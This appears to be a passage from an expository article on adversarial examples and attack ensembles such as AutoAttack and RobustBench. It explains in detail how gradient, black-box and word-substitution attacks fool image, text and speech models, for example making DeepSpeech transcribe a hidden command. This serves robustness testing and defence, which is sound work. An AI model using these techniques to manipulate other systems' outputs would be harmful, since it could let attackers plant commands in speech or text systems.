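# Attack ensembles for testing language and speech models against adversarial examples

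## Adversarial examples and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The limits usually keep the change so slight that a person would give the same answer as before. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph, shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The image classifier GoogLeNet then changed its label, which went from "panda" to "gibbon" according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

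A small change to a sentence or a recording can cause a model to make an error. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues give an example from a version of the language model BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when an attack replaced "film" with "films". In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner attacked the speech recognition system DeepSpeech. Their project page has two nearly identical recordings of one spoken sentence. DeepSpeech transcribes the first as "without the dataset the article is useless" and the second as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

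One formal statement covers all three cases. Let x be an input, y its correct answer and f(x) the model's answer. The perturbation set S(x) contains every changed version of x that the test allows the attacker to use. A changed input z is an adversarial example for x if

z ∈ S(x) and f(z) ≠ y.

For images, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define S(x) as all images within a distance ε of the original. The definition doesn't require a distance. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), S(x) contains every sentence that can be made by keeping each word or replacing it with one of its listed synonyms. A ten-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, permitted versions, including the original.

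The statement uses y, the answer for x, as the answer for z too. This is justified only if people would still judge y correct for every member of S(x), a property called validity. Validity is a fair assumption for pixels when ε is small enough, but it often fails for words.

### Measuring a change to an image

The distance between two images is usually measured by the l∞ or l2 norm of the pixel changes, both of which are lp norms. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute change. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

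If an attacker changes an image of four grey pixels with values from 0 to 255 by raising the first pixel by 3 and lowering the second by 4, the l∞ norm of the change is 4 and the l2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the attacker instead raises all four pixels by 4, the l∞ norm is still 4 but the l2 norm is 8.

The norm therefore determines which changes count as small. Croce and Hein rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, most of their tests use a limit of 8/255 in l∞ or 0.5 in l2. Under the l2 limit, an attacker can move one colour value by 127 of its 255 steps, although the l∞ limit allows only 8. Moving all 3,072 colour values by 8 steps each is within the l∞ limit, but it produces an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit.

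### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model consists of the perturbation set, the attacker's goal and the attacker's knowledge of the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of any claim that a model is robust, because no experiment could contradict the claim without one.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only with an answer the attacker chose beforehand. The two are equivalent for a review with two possible labels, but the difference matters a great deal for a transcript. Carlini and Wagner counted a success only when the output matched the chosen phrase exactly, and they argued that making a system write "sentense" for "sentence" does little for an attacker.

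A white-box attack can use the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack can use only its outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the black-box attacker as someone with query access, such as a cloud service customer who submits inputs and receives labels or confidence scores. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume the attacker has full knowledge, following the principle in cryptography that a design should stay secure even after its details become public.

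White-box access is valuable mainly because of the gradient. A model's loss is a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct answer, and the gradient lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes. An attacker can read off from the sign of each entry whether to brighten or darken that pixel. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the altered panda, moves every pixel at once by the full amount allowed:

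z = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

A targeted version computes the loss for the chosen wrong answer and subtracts the step instead. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger and widely used attack, takes many smaller steps. After each step, it moves the image back into the perturbation set if the image has left it.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such faint changes have so large an effect. Suppose that part of a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m and every input moves by ε in the harmful direction, the sum moves by εmn. With 3,000 inputs and an average weight size of 0.1, moving each input by 0.01 moves the sum by 3.

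Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If each of those 3,000 inputs moves by 0.01 in a random direction, and the weights are similar in size, the sum typically moves by about 0.05. Ordinary noise testing, which adds random disturbances and records the average result, therefore cannot replace an attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately.

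Whisper, a family of speech recognition models built to cope with varied acoustic conditions, does well on ordinary speech. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a word error rate of 4.75% for Whisper-small on clean English recordings. Word error rate is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. The rate rose to 61.06% under PGD and to 99.52% under an attack designed to suppress the transcript.

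### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still handles correctly after the attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, count only inputs that the model answered correctly before the attack, so the two figures need not add up to 100%. In Croce and Hein's tests, the attacks reduced one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 87.14% to 44.04%, which is an attack success rate of 49.5% by this definition.

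A tester wants to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which f(z) = y for every z in S(x). Trying every z is infeasible because, for a single CIFAR-10 image and the usual l∞ limit, S(x) can contain around 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images. An attack tries only a tiny part of the set, where it is likely to find a z that f misclassifies.

The evidence that it returns is lopsided. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the input is certainly not robust. If it finds none, the input may be robust, or the search may have missed an example that exists, and Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, stresses that a different attack might still succeed on the same input. So the measured score can lie above the truth but not below it:

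true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack.

The inequality depends on the attack producing valid examples. If a z falls outside the permitted set, or people would answer it differently from the original input, the evaluation may wrongly count it as a break, and the score can end up too low.

Robust accuracy measured with a weak attack can be far above the true value. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its results as upper bounds. On one model for handwritten digits, its own attack and a version of PGD gave bounds that differed by more than 22%, so running only the weaker attack would have overstated the model's robustness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or merely a weak attack. Occasionally a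 certified bound, which is a proved minimum, is also available. For another digit model in Croce and Hein's tests, the proved minimum is 93.32% and the attacks give an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation limit. Croce and Hein measured 42.55% for one CIFAR-10 model at an l∞ limit of 4/255, and 6.36% for the same model at 8/255. Attacks search for the worst case within each input's perturbation set, but robust accuracy is still an average over the test inputs, so it can hide differences between them. Jung and Szyller mislabelled 1% of a model's training images, picking ones that seemed easy to push across the boundary between two labels. After training, a targeted attack restored the original label on 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the model had learned, compared with an attack success rate of 36.82%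 on ordinary images at the same limit.

### Two attacks on ten inputs

Missing an adversarial example always makes the model look more robust than it is, so testers run several attacks and combine the results. Suppose a model answers ten inputs correctly, and attacks A and B use the same perturbation set. Each attack makes the model fail on four of the inputs, marked × below.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
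|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | × | × | × | × | | | | | | | 60% |
| Attack B | | | × | × | × | × | | | | | 60% |
| A or B | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |

Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Together, the attacks break six of the ten inputs, so the true robust accuracy is at most 40%. The bottom row shows this per-example union, which counts an input as broken if any attack breaks it. If B had broken the same four inputs as A, robust accuracy under the union would have been 60%, and if it had broken four different inputs, 20%. A second attack's own score doesn't show how much it adds, because that depends on which inputs it breaks.

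Goodfellow showed that reporting only the best single attack can badly understate a model's error rate. Suppose a tester has n attacks and n inputs, and each attack breaks exactly one input that no other attack breaks. The error rate under the best single attack is then 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, even though the attacks together break every input.

Real attacks overlap much more than that. On one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein's four attacks left robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, and their union left 29.35%. The paper that introduced the model had reported 58.6%. On another model, the union improved on the best single attack by only 0.01 percentage points. But a tester cannot know in advance which attack will be best, and on the first model, two of the four would each have given a robust accuracy about twice the union's.

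The union assumes an attacker who can try every attack and keep whichever works. This is reasonable in the white-box setting, where the attacker can test attacks on a private copy of the model. Goodfellow notes that it is less reasonable when a service bans accounts that appear to be testing attacks, or when the attacker has little time.

An attack ensemble is a set of different attacks run on the same model. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for images, consists of Croce and Hein's four attacks. An ensemble of models, by contrast, combines the predictions of several models to try to improve the answers, and can itself serve as a defence. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), an ensemble of models had 49.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 43.9% for its most robust member alone. Adding models to a defence may raise the true robust accuracy, whereas adding attacks to a test does not change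 the model and can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues consider audio the domain most similar to images, because a recording is also a long list of nearly continuous numbers. They consider language much less similar, because words are discrete. Morris and colleagues add that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so a limit on text changes cannot be based on what readers fail to notice. How must the perturbation set, the attacks and the scoring change when an attacker edits words or alters a recording instead of changing pixels? What would an attack ensemble for language or speech models need before its failure to find an adversarial example for an input counted as good evidence of robustness?

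## AutoAttack, the standard attack ensemble for images

Until 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence against adversarial examples tested it with PGD or a weaker attack, and chose the attack's settings themselves. Other researchers later broke many of these defences. Croce and Hein found that even researchers trying to follow existing guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that works without being retuned for each defence, and built AutoAttack to provide one.

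The standard version of AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every model and counts an example as broken if any attack succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, already existed. Croce and Hein recommended the ensemble as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### Projected gradient descent and its step size

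Each step of PGD has a size η, and a projection P returns a stray image to the nearest point in the perturbation set. Under an l∞ limit, one step is

next x = P(x + η · sign(gradient of the loss at x)).

The projection here is just clipping. If a pixel starts at 100 out of 255 and the limit is 8/255, its value must stay between 92 and 108, so a step that would take it to 110 ends at 108.

PGD uses a constant step size η, and its results depend heavily on the value chosen. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on robust models for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not give better final results. A large number of iterations is therefore poor evidence that an attack was strong.

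Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of a pixel's permitted range, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 iterations these checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves its step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve the step size at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

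At iteration 22, for example, the attack can keep its step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. After each halving, it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far, because short steps search only near their starting point. The long first interval gives the attack time to explore the perturbation set, and the shorter later intervals let it narrow the search. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, so the search keeps some of its direction. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

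Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l∞ robustness. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions involved gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. On those models, PGD did best with its largest step size, 2ε, which makes it behave more like random search than steady gradient ascent.

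### Why the loss function matters

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and answers with the class whose logit is highest. Cross-entropy turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1, and then takes −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i,

where ∇z_i is the gradient of class i's logit and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the model is almost certain of the correct answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. Computers store such numbers with limited precision and round the smallest ones to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow.

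A defence can cause this without changing any of the model's answers by multiplying all the logits by a constant. Suppose a model gives three classes the logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Then p_y is about 0.67 and the gradient is informative. Multiplying the logits by 200 gives 400, 200 and 0. The order of the classes and the adversarial examples stay the same, but the strongest wrong class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero.

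Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered the accuracy only to 79.67%, which made the model look almost perfectly robust. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

Their remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

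DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, and adding a constant cancels out in both. The logits 2, 1, 0 and the logits 400, 200, 0 both give −0.5. The loss stays negative while the model is right and turns positive once a wrong class takes the lead. On the defence with the vanishing gradients, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and five random restarts left 44.50%.

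An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of DLR. It is about as effective as DLR on average, but the robust accuracy measured with it was up to 21 points higher on some models and never more than 5 points lower.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2).

The denominator includes the fourth-highest logit z₄ so that the loss still has a gradient when t is the third-ranked class. If the denominator were z₁ − z₃, it would equal the numerator for any correctly classified image in that case, and the loss would be stuck at −1. The attack makes one run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, and any wrong answer counts as a success. Nine targeted runs were stronger than five untargeted ones on 35 of 36 models for colour photographs,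 and on one of those models robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%.

### FAB and Square Attack

Auto-PGD looks for any adversarial example within distance ε, whereas FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the nearest one, even if it is farther away than ε. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a wrong class as flat near the current image. It estimates the distance to that boundary by dividing the gap between the two classes' logits by the rate at which moving the image can close it. If the gap is 3 and closes by 6 per unit of distance, the estimated distance is 0.5. FAB moves the image towards the estimated boundary while pulling it back towards the original, then repeats the estimate from the new position. It keeps the misclassified image closest to the original, and the attack succeeds if that image is within ε.

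Untargeted FAB compares the correct class with every other class at each iteration, which takes too much time and memory when a dataset has hundreds of classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version of FAB too.

Square Attack is a black-box attack that computes no gradients. It changes the pixels in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the model's scores move in the attacker's favour. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. Because the attack needs only the scores, a defence that makes the gradients useless does not stop it.

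| Attack | Access | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | White-box | One run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | White-box | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
| Targeted FAB | White-box | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
| Square Attack | Black-box | One run of 5,000 queries |

The software runs the attacks in this order. It drops each image as soon as one attack succeeds on it and passes only the rest to the next attack, as *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) describes. This gives the same per-example union as running every attack on every image, but takes less computation.

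### The test on published defences

In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. Most came from recent papers at leading conferences. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of 48 models below the figure in the original paper, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The other model had a robust accuracy of 52.84% under AutoAttack. Its developers had reported 52.81%, using a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

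Randomised defences, whose output varies from run to run, needed different settings. Croce and Hein's basic settings averaged over repeated passes through the model, used only untargeted losses, left out FAB and cut Square Attack to 1,000 iterations. They skipped the averaging for one family of models. In all nine evaluations the score fell below the published one, and in seven it fell by more than 10 points.

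No single attack could safely have replaced the ensemble. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was the most dependable, never falling more than 12 percentage points short of the best attack on any model. The largest shortfall was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The 89-point shortfall occurred on a model that kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy but 0.00% under targeted DLR. Square Attack was usually the weakest of the four on colour photographs, but it lowered accuracy below the published figure on all nine models for handwritten digits.

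A defence by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng shows how the four parts combine. Their network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the image changes and the gradient is a poor guide. The model classified 79.28% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The attacks gave these results:

| | Robust accuracy |
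|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| Union of the four | 18.50% |

FAB broke no images because its estimate of the decision boundary relies on the gradient. Square Attack broke 5,884. The two versions of Auto-PGD were far weaker, but together they broke 194 images that Square Attack had missed, which lowered robust accuracy by the last 1.94 points. A tester using only the three white-box attacks would have measured robust accuracy of up to 32.34%.

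The fixed settings were enough to show that the defence was weak, but 18.50% was still much too high an estimate of its robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 of the images, robust accuracy fell to 8.0%.

### RobustBench

Croce and Hein's 2020 results became a public leaderboard, which grew into RobustBench. Only RobustBench is still maintained. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models there in four categories: 98 for CIFAR-10 under the l∞ limit of 8/255, 20 for CIFAR-10 under l2, 38 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 30 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. The models in the main ranking, CIFAR-10 under l∞, date from 2018 to 2024.

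The highest accuracy under attack for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the 2020 test was 59.53%. That model is now 36th on RobustBench. The leader, from 2024, has 73.71%, and its developers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. Nearly all the leading models rely on adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. An ordinary model at the bottom of the table has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

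Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the 98 models averaged 12.01 points below the best non-robust model's 99.50%. Part of that gap comes from network design, since it shrinks to 7.59 points when the models are compared with non-robust ones of the same or a closely related design.

RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack score alongside the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has established. Another column flags entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable. The Xiao model has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, but its lowest listed accuracy is 7.40%, found with 30 restarts of Square Attack.

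The difference can also matter at the top of the table. MeanSparse has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is why Bunzel calls it the most robust model. RobustBench ranks it second because a version of Auto-PGD with a workaround for the model's unusual layers reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made on the model it was built from. Both corrections came from adaptive attacks, which a fixed ensemble cannot include because each is designed for one defence.

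### Cheaper and automatic ensembles

Melis and colleagues tested how much each of AutoAttack's four attacks contributes by removing them one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For a large adversarially trained model under the l∞ limit, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy found adversarial examples for 28.6% of the images, and adding the targeted version raised this to 32.2%. Adding FAB and Square Attack left the rate at 32.2% but increased the average number of passes through the model from 1,440 to 6,683 per image. Results were nearly the same for two other standard robust models.

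The results differed on a fourth model, whose defence relies on gradient masking. The two versions of Auto-PGD reached 75.6%, FAB added nothing, and Square Attack raised the figure to 86.5%. Square Attack is therefore a useful precaution, because it is worthless on most current models but essential on a few, and a tester facing a new defence does not know beforehand whether it will be needed.

The case for including FAB is weaker. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves it out of the ensemble as too weak against the models tested. In 2020, FAB was the strongest single attack on several defences, but those defences have since dropped to the bottom of the leaderboard.

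If the best choice of attacks depends on the models, a program might choose better than an expert. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) present such a program, AutoAE, in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of iterations that break the most additional images per iteration. Suppose attack A breaks 40 images in 100 iterations and attack B breaks 30 in 50. AutoAE adds B first because it breaks 0.6 images per iteration, compared with 0.4 for A. If A would break only 15 of the images that B missed, its rate falls to 0.15, and AutoAE would next choose an attack C that breaks 10 of those images in 40 iterations, a rate of 0.25.

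Liu and colleagues proved that AutoAE's greedy rule builds an ensemble that reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest success rate possible with the same attacks and the same total number of iterations. The proof relies on the fact that an attack never adds more to an ensemble than it would have added to a smaller part of that ensemble. The guarantee covers only the model and images used to build the ensemble, so its performance on any other defence has to be tested by experiment.

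Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for l∞ and one for l2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that ranked well below the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. They then ran both ensembles unchanged on 45 of the leaderboard's leading defences. The ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack in all but one case, and did the same against Composite Adversarial Attack, an earlier automatic method that chains attacks so that each starts from the image the previous one produced.

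AutoAE's gains were small. On the model that then led the CIFAR-10 l∞ table, it lowered robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.53%, and most of the other differences were also a few hundredths of a point. In the one case where it did worse, the difference was 0.02 points. This suggests that AutoAttack was already close to what the known gradient attacks could achieve against adversarially trained models at the standard limits, and that the main room for improvement was in reducing computation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reports lower robust accuracies than existing methods on nearly 50 models with about a tenth of the iterations, by choosing better starting points and abandoning images that look too hard to break.

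### Minimum-norm ensembles

Scionis and colleagues published a more basic criticism in July 2026. AutoAttack tests a model at a single limit ε, does not measure how close its result comes to the worst case, and does not let the user trade computation against attack strength.

They replace attacks that have a fixed limit on the size of the change with minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, search for the smallest change that causes an error. A minimum-norm attack returns the size of that change for each image, and the robust accuracy at any limit is the share of images for which this size exceeds the limit. Plotting robust accuracy against the limit gives a robustness curve.

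Suppose two models are tested on the same five images. The attacks find adversarial examples at distances of 3, 9, 9, 10 and 10 for model A, measured in 255ths, and at 2, 5, 12, 14 and 16 for model B. At a limit of 8/255, A has a robust accuracy of 80% and B has 60%. At 11/255, A drops to 0% while B stays at 60%. A leaderboard fixed at 8/255 would rank A first without showing that A loses its lead at a slightly larger limit.

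Rankings of real models also change with the perturbation limit. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 models at ten limits. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places across those limits, and under l∞ all ten ImageNet defences shifted by at least two. However, some of the limits are far from the standard one, and the paper shows only one pair of models under l∞ that changes order beyond the standard limit.

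To measure how good an ensemble is, they define the attack frontier, which uses the smallest distance that any attack in a large pool has found for each image. The frontier extends the per-example union from a single limit to every limit. An ensemble scores 100% if its own curve coincides with the frontier, and less the further its curve lies above it. Like robust accuracy under attack, the frontier is an upper bound on true robustness, and a new attack could lower it.

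Scionis and colleagues then built ensembles much as AutoAE does, at each step adding the attack that brought the curve closest to the frontier per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They built ensembles with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue only if the result is close. If a new defence's curve at 4,000 queries lies below an established defence's curve at 12,000, the tester can stop, because further queries can only lower the new defence's curve. This comparison holds only for the established defence's current score, which a stronger attack might also lower.

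On 13 models that had played no part in building the ensembles, the largest version came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack for all 13 under l1, which adds up the absolute pixel changes, for 12 under l2 and for 10 under l∞. The result was different at AutoAttack's own standard limits:

| Norm | Models on which the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in robust accuracy |
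|---|---|---|
| l1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so AutoAttack remains slightly ahead in the l∞ setting that researchers use most. It also needs fewer queries there, between 192 and 6,691 per image on average depending on the model, because it stops working on an image once it finds an adversarial example. The new l∞ ensembles use most of their queries on a minimum-norm version of AutoAttack's Auto-PGD.

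Scionis and colleagues include no black-box attacks in their pool, and they acknowledge that it therefore cannot fairly test a defence that masks its gradients. A tester would still need something like Square Attack for a model like Xiao's.

### What the design assumes

The automatic and minimum-norm ensembles change which attacks run and for how long. They keep AutoAttack's account of what an image is, what a small change is and what an error is. That account rests on five assumptions:

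- Inputs are continuous. Auto-PGD and FAB add a small amount to a pixel value and expect a slightly different image. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "film" to "films", so an attack on text has to search among whole edits.
- The projection has a simple formula. After any step, the attack can compute the nearest permitted image at once, by clipping each pixel under l∞ or by shortening the whole change under l2. Nobody has such a formula for the nearest sentence with the same meaning.
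- Everyone agrees on one norm and one limit. FAB minimises the norm directly, and RobustBench keeps a separate table for each. The choice is not neutral even for images: in Scionis and colleagues' rankings of 20 CIFAR-10 defences over their whole robustness curves, the defence that came first under l∞ came 16th under l2.
- The label stays fixed. All four attacks count any change of answer as an error by the model, and none checks the validity of the changed image.
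- There are enough classes. The DLR loss needs a third-highest logit, its targeted form needs a fourth, and nine target classes need at least ten classes in all. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has two logits, while a speech recognition system produces transcripts of any length and has no fixed list of classes from which to pick nine.

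## Which changes to a text count as small

An attacker can shift a pixel by one step in 255 without any viewer noticing. But the smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole character, and readers can usually see it. Some edits escape notice, such as inserting a zero-width space or replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", because the text looks the same on screen even though the model receives a different string. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) treats such edits as the one notable exception to the rule that readers can tell when someone has altered a text.

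Invisible edits also have to reach the recipient unchanged. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent test messages from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both ordinary SMS and the newer RCS standard. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact, but the messaging app corrupted a control character that reverses the displayed order of text before the message was sent, so they left that character out of their threat model.

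For visible edits, the obvious substitute for a pixel norm is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "love" to "hate" takes three substitutions, and misspelling "sweet and" as "swet adn" takes one deletion and two substitutions. Both edits have a distance of three, but the first reverses a film review while the second leaves it readable. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) give examples of both in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*.

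Even as a share of the text's length, the edit that reverses the meaning is smaller than the two misspellings. Changing "love" to "hate" alters 2.9% of the characters in a 104-character review, while the misspellings alter 5.9% of a 51-character sentence. Counted in words, the reversal changes one of 22 and the misspellings change two of nine.

### Character, word and sentence edits

Chen and colleagues sort edits by the unit the attacker changes. Their examples all start from the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy."

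| Level | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Typing error | "swet adn playful" |
| Character | Look-alike character | "ŝmârt" |
| Character | Sound-alike spelling | "I wotch" |
| Word | Synonym | "sweet and naughty" |
| Word | Word that fits the context | "romantic teleplay" |
| Word | Different inflection | "I watched" |
| Sentence | New sentence structure | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." |
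| Sentence | Irrelevant addition | "True is not False." at the end |

The attacker takes synonyms from a thesaurus or a similar database. To find words that fit the context, the attacker uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. The model produces words that are likely in that position, and an antonym can be as likely as a synonym. Synonyms from a thesaurus can also change the meaning. For example, "naughty" can replace "playful" in a description of a puppy, but not in a description of a romantic comedy.

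According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), letting the attacker insert any character or word is the simplest and most effective approach, but the text is very likely to lose its grammar and meaning. Some character edits instead imitate human mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key or making a common misspelling like "acheive".

### Measures of similarity

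Asking people to judge every candidate during an attack would be too slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes, so attacks use automatic measures. Three other measures are common besides edit distance and the share of words changed.

The first is embedding similarity. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and aims to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

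cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of two text vectors, cos(u, v), is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A minimum similarity of 0.9 allows an angle of about 26 degrees, and 0.98 allows about 11. If both vectors have length 1, the square of the straight-line distance between them is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so a similarity of at least 0.9 is equivalent to a distance of at most about 0.45. This resembles the l2 limit for images, but an attacker cannot choose any point within the limit, because most points in the space are not the vector of any text.

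Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 200 means that, on average, the model predicts each next word only as well as a random guess among 200 equally likely words. An attack can reject candidates whose perplexity is much higher than the original's. It can also run a grammar checker such as LanguageTool, which applies thousands of hand-written rules, and reject candidates with new errors.

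Each measure can wrongly reject a change or wrongly accept one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a favourable review containing "chancs" and "takke", which a similarity or perplexity filter might reject even though real users write like that and the meaning is intact. The encoder used to measure similarity is itself a neural network with faults, so an attack that must keep similarity above 0.98 may find a text that the encoder scores as similar although its meaning has changed. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore proposes evaluating constraints by attacking them directly.

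Chen and colleagues compared filters based on grammar, similarity and perplexity with human judgements of validity. They sorted altered texts into five levels by each filter's score and checked whether people accepted more texts at the higher levels. None of the three filters gave a consistent trend. The amount of editing, measured in a way suited to each type of edit, predicted the human judgements better.

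### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues replace the single distance limit used for images with a list of pass-or-fail constraints. The perturbation set S(x) contains every changed text that passes all of them. They group the constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
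|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Heavy misspelling, such as "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

The last example keeps the meaning and the grammar, but "gonna" entered the language about two centuries after Shakespeare.

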